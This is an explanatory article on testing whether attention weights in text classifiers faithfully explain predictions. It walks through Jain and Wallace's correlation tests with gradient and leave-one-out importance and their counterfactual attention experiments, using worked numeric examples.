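# Testing attention as an explanation: correlation with gradient importance and counterfactual attention weights

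## Attention weights and the two conditions for calling them an explanation

Attention is a component of neural networks that process text. It takes one vector for each word of the input and combines them into a single vector by weighted average. The attention weights determine how much each word counts in that average. They are nonnegative and sum to one, so they look like shares of the credit for the network's output. Researchers have often treated them that way, shading each word of the input by its weight and presenting the darkest words as the reason for the prediction.

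In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this reading. They set two conditions that attention weights should meet if they explain a prediction, and checked both on models for text classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The weights often failed, and other researchers have since disputed the conditions themselves. Understanding either the tests or the dispute requires knowing what the weights apply to, which is less obvious than shaded text makes it look.

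### What an attention layer computes

The tested models share one design. Each takes a text of $T$ words and uses an embedding matrix, in effect a lookup table, to turn each word into a vector of $d$ numbers. At this stage, a word such as "waste" has the same vector in every text.

An encoder then turns the $T$ word vectors into $T$ hidden states, $h_1, \dots, h_T$, one per word position, each a vector of $m$ numbers. Jain and Wallace mostly used a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network), a recurrent encoder that processes the text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. One pass runs from left to right and another from right to left, and the hidden state at each position joins the two summaries end to end. The hidden state at the fifth word can therefore hold information about the first word and the fiftieth.

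For contrast, Jain and Wallace also built models with a much simpler average encoder. It passes each word vector separately through one linear layer and then sets negative numbers to zero. No word influences the hidden state of another, so the hidden state at "waste" reflects only that word.

Next, a scoring function $\phi$ compares each hidden state with a query $Q$, a vector that represents, for instance, the question to answer. Jain and Wallace used two common scoring functions. Additive scoring is a small neural network of its own, with parameters $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ that training adjusts along with the rest of the model:

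$$\phi(h_t, Q) = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q)$$

Scaled dot-product scoring multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length:

$$\phi(h_t, Q) = \frac{h_t \cdot Q}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Either way each word now has a score, which may be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

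$$\hat\alpha_t = \frac{\exp \phi(h_t, Q)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \exp \phi(h_k, Q)}$$

Three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer then forms the weighted sum of the hidden states, and a final classifier with parameters $\theta$ turns that sum into a prediction, where $\sigma$ is the function that converts raw outputs into probabilities:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat\alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat y = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

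Everything the classifier gets from the attended text comes through $h_\alpha$, so it seems natural to look for the reasons there. However, the attention weights multiply hidden states rather than words. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that the weights describe one point in the computation, where each word's representation may already include information from other words. With a BiLSTM, a weight of 0.67 on "waste" is a weight on whatever the encoder has stored at that word's position.

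The query depends on the task, and in question answering it is the encoded question. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) made questions from the bullet-point summaries that accompany CNN and Daily Mail news stories by blanking out one name at a time. In one of their models, a bidirectional encoder processes the question, its final forward and backward states together form the query, and the model assigns weights to the words of the news story. Jain and Wallace used the CNN stories and bAbI, a collection of very short artificial stories. In one bAbI example, the query is the encoded question "Where is Sandra?", and the model distributes its weights over a story in which John and then Sandra travel to the garden.

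In natural language inference, the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The encoded hypothesis is the query, and the attention weights are over the words of the premise. In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, the premise is about a man standing outside an ice cream shop with his bike, and the hypothesis is that a man is running on foot. The words of the hypothesis get no weights, so a heatmap of this model can highlight only words in the premise.

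Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, call these pair-sequence tasks because the input consists of two texts. Sentiment and topic classification are single-sequence tasks, so there is no second text to supply a query. Bastings and Filippova describe the two usual ways to handle this. Either $Q$ becomes a vector of trained parameters that is the same for every input, or the term $W_2 Q$ is dropped from the additive formula. A word's score in a film-review classifier therefore depends on the hidden state at that word and on constants, while in an inference model it also changes with the hypothesis.

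### From weights to reasons

The practice of interpreting attention weights began in machine translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced additive attention so that a translation model would no longer have to compress a whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector. They also plotted the weights, with English words along one side and French along the other, and took the plots to show which source positions the model had treated as more important for each translated word. Anyone who knows both languages can check such a plot. For example, when the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight for "zone" correctly fell on "Area", two words further along.

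Classifying a restaurant review offers no such check, but the practice spread to classification. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, likened the trained vector in their model to a fixed query, "what is the informative word", and wrote that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to a decision. Their heatmaps of Yelp reviews highlight "delicious", "amazing" and "terrible". One favourable review contains the sentence "I don't even like scallops", which sounds negative on its own and received little weight. Yang and colleagues concluded that the model had identified the review as positive from the context and so ignored the sentence. Their only evidence for this explanation was the sentence's low weight in the heatmap.

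*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformer models fail, reports that attention weights are still widely used to debug and analyse models, despite the debate over what they show.

Jain and Wallace open with a film review whose writer wondered after fifteen minutes whether to leave the cinema, fall asleep or keep watching, and who ends by calling the film a waste of time. A BiLSTM classifier gives the review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Its attention weights are concentrated on the word "waste", so it seems obvious that the model called the review negative largely because of that word.

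They then replaced the attention weights with a set that emphasized entirely different words, notably "was", and left the rest of the model unchanged. The score was still 0.01. The obvious reading of this second heatmap would be that "was" determined the score, which nobody would believe. Randomly shuffling the original weights among the words also changed the output little, by a median of 0.006.

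### Faithful and plausible explanations

The heatmap that highlights "waste" is convincing because a human reader would have picked the same word, but it may not describe how the model made its prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction.

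Their example of why this matters is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind here because, unlike an obviously bad one, it gives the judge no reason to be suspicious.

Asking people whether a heatmap looks right cannot show whether it is faithful. If they already knew how the model reasons, they would not need the heatmap. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

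Jain and Wallace test whether attention weights are faithful, meaning that they indicate *why* a model made its prediction. A researcher who uses a heatmap only to give readers a plausible rationale is making a weaker claim. Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can compare a heatmap directly with the model's "true reasoning process". Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the field has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, but they offer a way forward. Presenting a heatmap as an explanation implies that some parts of the input matter more to the model's decision than others, and that claim has consequences researchers can check.

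### The two conditions

Jain and Wallace's conditions are two such consequences. If attention provides a faithful explanation, they write, one might expect the following to hold:

1. "Attention weights should correlate with feature importance measures (e.g., gradient-based measures)."
2. "Alternative (or *counterfactual*) attention weight configurations ought to yield corresponding changes in prediction." If they do not, Jain and Wallace add, the alternative weights are equally plausible as explanations. ("Plausible" has its everyday sense here: the alternative is just as good a candidate.)

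The correlation condition compares attention with other measures of a word's importance that have a plainer meaning. Gradient importance is the size of the change in the output for a small change in one input word. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the output when the word is deleted. Both are computed from the model's behaviour, without human opinions about which words ought to matter. If "waste" drove the verdict, disturbing or deleting it should move the score more than doing the same to "theater", and ranking the words by attention weight should give much the same order as ranking them by either measure. For the film review, the rank correlation between attention and gradient importance was weak, at 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

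The condition on counterfactual weights comes from what people ordinarily mean by a reason. Someone who says that the model called the review negative *because* it emphasised "waste" implies that the verdict might have been different if the emphasis had been elsewhere. The test keeps the hidden states $h_t$ as the encoder produced them, replaces the weights $\hat\alpha$ with others, and recomputes the weighted sum and the prediction. If the prediction does not change, the original heatmap was one of several equally consistent with the same output. When one heatmap emphasises "waste" and another emphasises "was", Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

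*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), the best-known reply, calls the two conditions consistency and exclusivity. Consistency means that attention weights agree with other importance measures, and exclusivity means that only one set of weights goes with a given prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter mainly dispute the exclusivity condition.

### Measuring a change in the prediction and in the weights

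The condition on counterfactual weights refers to "alternative" weights and "corresponding" changes but doesn't specify how different the weights must be or how much the prediction must change. Jain and Wallace make it measurable with one distance for predictions and another for weights.

For predictions they use the total variation distance (TVD). A prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each possible label. Write $\hat y_c$ for the probability of label $c$ under the original attention weights and $\hat y'_c$ for its probability under the replaced ones. The TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences over all the labels:

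$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y, \hat y') = \tfrac12 \sum_{c} \left|\hat y_c - \hat y'_c\right|$$

Suppose a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.90 for negative and 0.10 for positive, and with replaced attention weights it gives 0.70 and 0.30. Each probability changes by 0.20, and the total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of these changes, or 0.20. The sum is halved because any probability one label loses is gained by another, so the sum counts every shift twice. With two labels, the TVD equals the change in the probability of either one. It ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 1, when each prediction is completely certain of a different label. The same TVD can change the predicted label for one review but not for another. If the probability of negative falls by 0.20, a review that started at 0.90 is still classified as negative, but one that started at 0.60 becomes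 positive.

For attention weights they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_t p_t \log (p_t / q_t)$, a standard measure of how far a distribution $p$ departs from a distribution $q$. The JSD compares each of the two sets of weights with their midpoint and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left[\alpha_1 \,\Big\|\, \frac{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2}{2}\right] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left[\alpha_2 \,\Big\|\, \frac{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2}{2}\right]$$

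Comparing each set of weights with their midpoint makes the measure symmetric and keeps it finite even when one set gives a word zero weight. With natural logarithms, the JSD cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69, however long the text is. It reaches this maximum only when no word has weight in both sets, for example when one set puts all its weight on "waste" and the other on "was".

An intermediate JSD can reflect a large change in attention. If a three-word text has weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, swapping the first two produces a heatmap that looks like the opposite of the original, yet the JSD is only about 0.31, less than half the maximum. A counterfactual set of weights with a JSD near 0.69 therefore puts almost no weight on the words that the original emphasised. If the TVD between the two predictions is also close to zero, the counterfactual condition has failed for that input.

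## How to measure agreement with gradients and word deletion

Jain and Wallace check the correlation condition with their Algorithm 1, which uses Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to compare attention weights with gradient importance and leave-one-out importance. For one text it goes as follows:

1. Run the trained model on the text and keep the attention weights $\hat\alpha$ and the prediction $\hat y$.
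2. For each word, take the derivative of the output with respect to that word and drop the sign. This is the word's gradient importance, $g_t$.
3. Compute Kendall's tau between $\hat\alpha$ and $g$. The result is $\tau_g$.
4. Delete each word in turn, run the model on the remaining words, and record the TVD between the new prediction and the original one. This is the word's leave-one-out importance, $\Delta\hat y_t$.
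5. Compute Kendall's tau between $\hat\alpha$ and $\Delta\hat y$. The result is $\tau_{loo}$.

They repeated this for every text in each dataset's test set and reported the mean and standard deviation of the correlations, along with the share of texts for which the correlation was statistically significant. The rankings covered only the story in question answering and only the premise in inference.

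### The gradient at a word

A derivative requires an input that can change by a small amount, but words are discrete. However, each word enters the model as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, 1 at the word's own entry and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix picks out the word's embedding. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, points out that one can treat the one-hot entries as continuous and differentiate with respect to them, even though they are always 0 or 1 for real text.

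That produces far too many numbers. With a vocabulary of 16,000 words there are 16,000 derivatives at each position, and a heatmap needs one. Jain and Wallace keep only the derivative for the word that is actually there:

$$g_t = \left|\,\sum_{w=1}^{|V|} \mathbb{1}[x_{tw}=1]\,\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_{tw}}\right|$$

Here $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $x_{tw}$ is the entry for word $w$ at position $t$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[x_{tw}=1]$ is 1 for the word that appears at position $t$ and 0 for all others, so the sum reduces to that word's term.

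By the chain rule, that term equals the dot product of the word's embedding $e_t$ and the gradient of the output with respect to the embedding:

$$g_t = \left| e_t \cdot \frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial e_t} \right|$$

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) derive this identity in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (this is Eric Wallace, not Byron Wallace). So the "gradient" in Algorithm 1 is what other papers call gradient times input, and Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) use that name for Jain and Wallace's measure in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*.

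The name matters to anyone repeating the test, because many researchers use "gradient" for a different score. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) lists several ways to turn the gradient vector into one number per word, including its average entry and its length. These scores can differ greatly from gradient times input. For example, if a word has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient there is (0.3, 0.6), the gradient's length is about 0.67, which might make the word the most important in the sentence. Gradient times input is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, which would make it the least important.

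The length of the gradient reflects how fast the output could change if the embedding moved in the direction that affects the output most. Gradient times input reflects how fast the output changes as the embedding shrinks towards zero. If that rate stayed constant as the embedding shrank, the product would equal the total effect of replacing the embedding with zeros. Wallace and colleagues therefore treat it as an approximation to deleting the word.

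On this reading, both halves of Algorithm 1 are meant to measure the same quantity, and one experiment by Wallace and colleagues suggests that the approximation can be close. They took positive film-review sentences containing "great", replaced it with a word such as "wonderful", and inserted "terribly" in front. They then ranked the words in each of the 66 resulting sentences from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.1 by gradient times input and 1.68 by deletion, so it was usually the most negative word by both measures. However, the experiment tests only one conspicuous word per sentence, while Kendall's tau gives equal weight to the order of all the unremarkable ones.

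Jain and Wallace drop the signs of the importance scores, which Wallace and colleagues had kept so they could label words as negative. Attention weights are never negative, so a heatmap can't mark a word as evidence against the verdict. If a negative review praises the acting, "superb" may push the score strongly away from the negative verdict, and a signed ranking would put it at the bottom. Taking the absolute value ranks the word by the size of its effect.

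A word that appears several times in a text, such as "the", has only one row in the embedding matrix, so differentiating with respect to that row gives the sum of the gradients over all its occurrences. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) recommends making a separate copy of the embedding for each occurrence, so that each position keeps its own gradient.

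### Holding the attention weights fixed

A word affects the output through the hidden states that the attention layer averages and through the attention weights, which the model computes from those hidden states. Jain and Wallace measure only the first effect. They disconnect the computation at the attention layer, so that the weights act as constants when they compute the gradient. They explain in their appendix that they want to know how much the output changes when a word changes slightly, "while paying the same amount of attention to said word" as the heatmap shows.

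The average encoder is the easiest place to see how much this choice matters, since changing a word there changes no hidden state but its own. Let $s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ be the raw output the classifier would produce if all the attention were on word $t$. The raw output for the whole text is then the weighted average $z = \sum_t \hat\alpha_t s_t$. Now change word $t$ slightly, and write $ds_t$ for the resulting change in $s_t$ and $d\phi_t$ for the change in the word's attention score. If the weights stay fixed, the raw output changes by

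$$dz_{\text{cut}} = \hat\alpha_t \, ds_t .$$

If the weights can change too, a higher score for word $t$ takes weight from all the other words, and differentiating the softmax adds a second term:

$$dz_{\text{full}} = \hat\alpha_t \, ds_t + \hat\alpha_t \,(s_t - z)\, d\phi_t .$$

The second term is the effect of shifting attention onto the word. It moves the output towards $s_t$ and is zero when $s_t$ equals the average. Lopardo and colleagues prove a formula with the same two parts for a transformer classifier with one attention layer.

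The second term can be much larger than the first. For example, in a strongly negative review with a raw output $z$ of −2.5, a neutral word such as "movie" might have an attention weight of 0.05 and an $s_t$ of 0. Suppose a small change to the word moves $s_t$ at a rate of 0.2 and its attention score at a rate of 1. With the attention weights fixed, the output changes at a rate of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. With the gradient flowing through the attention layer, the rate is 0.05 × (0.2 + 2.5) = 0.135, more than thirteen times as high. Nearly all of this comes from attention shifting to "movie" from the words that made the review negative.

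Whether that should count as the importance of "movie" depends on the question. A heatmap displays one particular set of weights, and its reader wants to know which words mattered given those weights, so the cut gradient fits that question well. But the cut gradient treats the weights as fixed. In the real model, changing a word also changes the weights, so the cut gradient leaves out any effect a word has by redirecting attention.

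Both formulas contain $\hat\alpha_t$ as a factor. With an average encoder, then, the attention weight is part of the gradient importance that Algorithm 1 compares it with, and some agreement follows from the arithmetic alone. Lopardo and colleagues make the same point about their single-layer model and warn that it may not hold for deeper ones. Nor does it hold for a BiLSTM, where word $t$ can affect the hidden state at every position $k$:

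$$\frac{\partial z_{\text{cut}}}{\partial x_{tw}} = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \hat\alpha_k \, \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x_{tw}}$$

A word with almost no attention weight can have a large gradient if its neighbours have high weights and their hidden states depend on it.

### Deleting the word

Leave-one-out importance needs no derivative and so no decision about where to cut one. Write $x_{-t}$ for the text without the word at position $t$. Then

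$$\Delta\hat y_t = \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(x_{-t}),\, \hat y(x)\big).$$

The model re-encodes the shortened text and computes new attention weights, so the change in the output includes the word's effects through both the encoder and the attention weights. If a model gives "the film was truly dull" a probability of 0.92 for negative and gives "the film was truly" a probability of 0.55, the leave-one-out importance of "dull" is 0.37. The TVD is never negative, so this measure, like the gradient, does not distinguish evidence for the verdict from evidence against it.

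Jain and Wallace point out that deletion doesn't require holding the attention weights fixed, which makes it a useful check on their gradient results. Attention correlated only modestly with both measures for most of their BiLSTM models, so holding the weights fixed can't be the whole reason attention and gradients disagree. If it were, attention would have agreed more closely with deletion.

Deleting a word is a much bigger change to the input than a derivative describes. In a recurrent model, it also puts the word's neighbours next to each other, and what remains may not be a sentence. Deletion is also slower, because it takes a new run for every word, whereas one forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all the words of a text. One of Jain and Wallace's tasks is to tell acute from chronic anaemia in hospital discharge summaries, which average 2,188 words. Its test set has 1,262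 summaries, so measuring leave-one-out importance takes about 2.8 million runs.

### Calculating Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. For every pair of words in the text, check whether the word with the higher attention weight also has the higher importance. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ pairs disagree, then for $n$ words without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The denominator is the total number of pairs. Here are invented values for a five-word review:

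| Word | Attention weight | Rank | Gradient importance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.05 | 5 | 0.20 | 2 |
| film | 0.15 | 2 | 0.10 | 3 |
| was | 0.08 | 4 | 0.02 | 5 |
| truly | 0.12 | 3 | 0.05 | 4 |
| dull | 0.60 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |

Five words make ten pairs. "Dull" comes first in both rankings, so its four pairs agree. "Film", "truly" and "was" come in the same order in both, so their three pairs also agree. "The" has the lowest attention weight but the second-highest gradient, so its pairs with "film", "truly" and "was" disagree. Seven pairs agree and three disagree, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

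Tau is only 0.4 here, even though both measures single out "dull" by a wide margin, because it ignores margins and treats every pair alike. Swapping the gradients of "truly" and "was" would lower tau to 0.2, and so would swapping those of "dull" and "the", though only the second swap changes which word ranks first. When there are no ties, the share of pairs that agree is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.4 means that 70 percent of pairs agree.

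Because tau compares only rankings, multiplying every gradient in a review by the same factor does not affect it. In a classifier with two labels, the derivative of the probability equals the derivative of the raw output times $\hat y(1-\hat y)$. For a review with a score of 0.01, that factor is about 0.01, which makes every gradient tiny but leaves the ranking unchanged. The choice of tau over other correlations also seems to matter little. Neely and colleagues, who compared attention with several newer importance measures in the same way, also computed Spearman and Pearson correlations and got similar results.

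Ties occur with an average encoder, for example, because two occurrences of "the" have identical hidden states and so identical weights and gradients. The standard routine in SciPy, a scientific library for Python, computes a version called tau-b, which adjusts the denominator for tied pairs and equals the formula above when there are no ties.

Each tau is computed from a single text. Pooling the words of many texts into one ranking would confuse a word's importance with the length of its text, because the attention weights in each text sum to one and so are smaller on average in longer texts.

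### Text length and significance

A positive tau can arise by chance, so Jain and Wallace also test each one for significance by comparing it with the values that unrelated rankings would produce. Five words can be ranked in 120 orders, and 58 of these give a tau of 0.4 or more, or -0.4 or less. If all orders are equally likely, the p-value for the example is 58/120, or about 0.48, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. A five-word text can meet that threshold only if the two rankings are identical or exactly reversed, because a single discordant pair raises the p-value to 0.08.

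For longer texts, tau between unrelated rankings follows roughly a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}.$$

At 180 words the standard deviation is 0.05, so a tau of 0.4 is eight standard deviations from zero and highly significant. The agreement is only as strong as in the five-word review, with 70 percent of pairs in the same order, but there are now 16,110 pairs instead of 10.

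The table shows the formula's results for the average text lengths of five of Jain and Wallace's datasets, with a p-value threshold of 0.05. For SNLI, their inference dataset, the length is that of a typical premise. SST consists of single sentences from film reviews, and IMDB consists of whole reviews.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Smallest significant tau, approximately |
|---|---|---|
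| SNLI | 14 | 0.39 |
| SST | 19 | 0.33 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.10 |
| CNN | 761 | 0.05 |
| Anaemia | 2,188 | 0.03 |

In an average discharge summary, a correlation is significant if just over 51 percent of pairs agree, while an average SNLI premise requires about 70 percent. Jain and Wallace warn that the share of significant texts depends largely on length, and their two film-review datasets illustrate this. Among negative texts, the mean $\tau_g$ for the BiLSTM was slightly lower on IMDB (0.37) than on SST (0.40), yet the correlation was significant for every IMDB review and for only 59 percent of the SST sentences. Anyone who compared the datasets by that share alone would conclude that attention agrees with gradients much better on IMDB.

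The standard deviation of tau needs the same caution because it depends on text length. It was 0.21 on SST and 0.07 on IMDB, but even for unrelated rankings it is 0.17 with 19 words and 0.05 with 179 words. Much of the difference between the datasets may therefore come from text length rather than the models, so it doesn't necessarily mean that attention behaves more erratically on SST.

Text length doesn't explain all of the variation. Neely and Schouten (2020), in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, wrote their own code for Algorithm 1 and applied it to SST and IMDB, with Jain and Wallace's data splits and model settings. For negative IMDB reviews, they found a mean $\tau_g$ of 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.18. Text length can't explain the gap between this and Jain and Wallace's result, because the reviews were the same, but the code and the trained models differed.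 A single trained model per dataset doesn't show how much the correlation would vary with retraining. In their later study, Neely and colleagues trained three copies of each model from different random starting points.

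## How to change the attention weights and measure the effect

Kendall's tau measures how closely attention weights agree with other scores, but not whether the model's prediction depends on those particular weights. Jain and Wallace test this by editing the weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. Any change in the output then comes from the weights alone, unlike with deletion.

"Attention is not Explanation" gives two ways to choose the new weights. Algorithm 2 shuffles the weights the model computed. Algorithm 3 searches for weights that differ as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged.

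### Shuffling the weights

For one text, Algorithm 2 goes as follows:

1. Run the trained model on the text and keep the hidden states $h$, the attention weights $\hat\alpha$ and the prediction $\hat y$.
2. Reassign the weights to the word positions at random, so that "waste" might get the weight that "theater" had.
3. Recompute the weighted sum and the prediction from the original hidden states, and record the TVD from $\hat y$.
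4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 shuffles, and take the median of the 100 TVDs.

The encoder runs once per text, and each shuffle repeats only the weighted sum and the final classifier. The test therefore takes much less compute than leave-one-out importance, even for long discharge summaries.

The median describes a typical shuffle. Suppose a 19-word sentence contains one word whose hidden state would reverse the model's prediction if that word got most of the attention. Only about one shuffle in 19 gives that word the largest weight, so these reversals barely affect the median.

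A small median change is also not very informative if the original weights were nearly equal, because shuffling equal weights changes nothing in any model. Jain and Wallace therefore plot the median against the largest original weight in each text, in four bands from 0–0.25 up to 0.75–1. The texts to look for are those in the top band with a small median change. Their heatmaps highlight one word, but moving that emphasis to another word at random barely changes the output.

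Shuffling keeps the same set of numbers, so the new heatmap is exactly as concentrated as the old one. Other random replacements don't preserve this concentration. In *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, Rašajski et al. (2026) train models on faces and use random attention weights in the training signal. They draw a number from a standard normal distribution for each position and apply a softmax. For a 179-word review, the largest weight drawn this way would typically be about 0.05. If the original heatmap had 0.8 on a single word, such a draw would both move the emphasis and flatten it, so either could change the prediction.

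### Searching for the most different weights

Algorithm 3 looks for $k$ sets of weights, $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$, that solve this problem:

$$\max_{\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(k)}} f \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big[\hat y(x,\alpha^{(i)}),\, \hat y(x,\hat\alpha)\big] \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i,$$

$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}\big[\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha\big] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}\big[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}\big].$$

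The first sum is larger when each candidate differs more from the original weights. The second is larger when the candidates differ more from one another, which discourages the search from returning $k$ copies of one answer. The second sum has much less influence. It covers $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, each with a JSD of at most 0.69, and is divided by $k(k-1)$, so it adds at most about 0.35, while the first sum can reach $0.69k$.

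A prediction counts as unchanged if its TVD from the original is at most $\epsilon$. Jain and Wallace set $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. The threshold is higher for question answering because the model chooses among many possible answers, and small shifts in their probabilities add up. If the probabilities of 100 answers each change by 0.001, the TVD is 0.05, while the same change in each of two labels gives a TVD of 0.001.

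Gradient methods do not handle a strict limit easily, so Jain and Wallace replace it with a penalty and maximise the result with Adam, a standard optimiser:

$$f - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\!\Big(0,\ \mathrm{TVD}\big[\hat y(x,\alpha^{(i)}),\, \hat y(x,\hat\alpha)\big] - \epsilon\Big), \qquad \lambda = 500.$$

Their paper prints a plus sign in front of the penalty. As written, the formula would reward candidates for changing the prediction, so code based on it should subtract the penalty instead. The paper also doesn't give $k$ or the number of optimisation steps, and both can affect how well the search works.

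The penalty discourages overshooting the threshold but doesn't rule it out. With five candidates, one that exceeds $\epsilon$ by 0.01 loses a full point, more than its distance from the original could ever earn. Exceeding $\epsilon$ by 0.001 costs only 0.1, which may be worth paying. The algorithm therefore checks every candidate again at the end:

1. Encode the text once and keep $h$, $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat y$.
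2. Maximise the penalised objective over the $k$ candidates.
3. For each candidate, recompute the prediction from the original hidden states, and record its TVD from $\hat y$ and the JSD between the candidate and $\hat\alpha$.
4. Drop every candidate whose TVD exceeds $\epsilon$ and report the largest JSD among the rest, or zero if none remain.

Jain and Wallace call the result the $\epsilon$-max JSD and suggest it as a measure of how much to trust a heatmap. A value near the maximum of 0.69 is a reason to trust the heatmap less. They also plot this score against the largest original weight, since intuitively a sharply peaked heatmap should be harder to replace.

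To find counterfactual attention weights, Jain and Wallace look for the largest change to the weights that leaves the prediction unchanged. "Counterfactual explanation" usually means the opposite, the smallest change to the input that moves the prediction to a chosen target. *CAR-MIL* (2026) applies this usual meaning to attention weights.

In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) ran both algorithms on hospital notes and also replaced the attention weights with ones derived from a logistic regression, without using chance or a search. Logistic regression is a much simpler model that gives each word in the vocabulary one fixed coefficient. They applied a softmax to the absolute coefficients of the words in a note to get the new attention weights. People can read this model directly, so the replacement heatmap has a clear meaning.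 For one note, using these weights changed the neural model's output from 0.798 to 0.800.

### A three-word example

The two procedures can give different results for the same text. In an invented example, a classifier with two labels is given the review "Loved it, truly". As before, a word's contribution $s_t$ is the raw output with all the attention on that word, and $z$ is the weighted average of the contributions. The three words contribute 4, 0 and 2, and the model's weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so the heatmap shades "truly" most heavily. The weighted average is $z = 0.4 + 0 + 1.6 = 2$, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 0.88 for positive.

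| Weights on "loved", "it", "truly" | Raw output | Probability of positive | TVD from original | JSD from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 (original) | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.968 | 0.087 | 0.31 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.235 | 0.31 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.42 |

Two of the three weights are equal, so shuffling can produce only the first three rows. Of 100 shuffles, about 33 don't change the prediction, 33 change it by 0.087 and 33 change it by 0.235. The median change is 0.087, so shuffling this review's weights typically does change the prediction.

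No shuffle can produce the last row, because it uses different numbers. Those weights give "truly" no attention and the other two words half each. The prediction is exactly the same, because half of 4 plus half of 0 is 2, which is what "truly" contributes alone. So the search finds an $\epsilon$-max JSD of about 0.42 for a text on which the permutation test finds a noticeable effect. The results are compatible, since the permutation test measures what usually happens when the emphasis moves, while the search checks only whether some very different set of weights gives nearly the same prediction.

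None of the weights in the table changes the predicted label, and no other weights could make it negative. A weighted average of 4, 0 and 2 can't fall below 0, so the probability of positive can't fall below 0.5. The label could become negative only if at least one word had a negative contribution. Vashishth and colleagues repeated the permutation test with 100 shuffles and the median TVD, and also measured how much accuracy a model loses when its weights are shuffled. Accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes, so even the drop from 0.88 to 0.65 wouldn't affect it.

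### When the search succeeds and when it fails

The last row of the table is an instance of a general recipe. With two labels, the classifier sees the attended text only through the single number $z$. Take any word $a$ that contributes more than $z$ and any word $b$ that contributes less. Putting a weight of

$$w = \frac{z - s_b}{s_a - s_b}$$

on $a$ and the rest on $b$ reproduces the original prediction exactly. A 179-word film review offers thousands of pairs to try. If even one suitable pair consists of words that the original heatmap barely shaded, the JSD will be close to its maximum. Wiegreffe and Pinter point to this freedom when they write that 179 numbers are being combined into one, and *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) calls it unsurprising that several sets of weights give the same prediction. More labels leave less freedom. Matching a prediction over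 $C$ labels exactly means matching $C-1$ probabilities at once.

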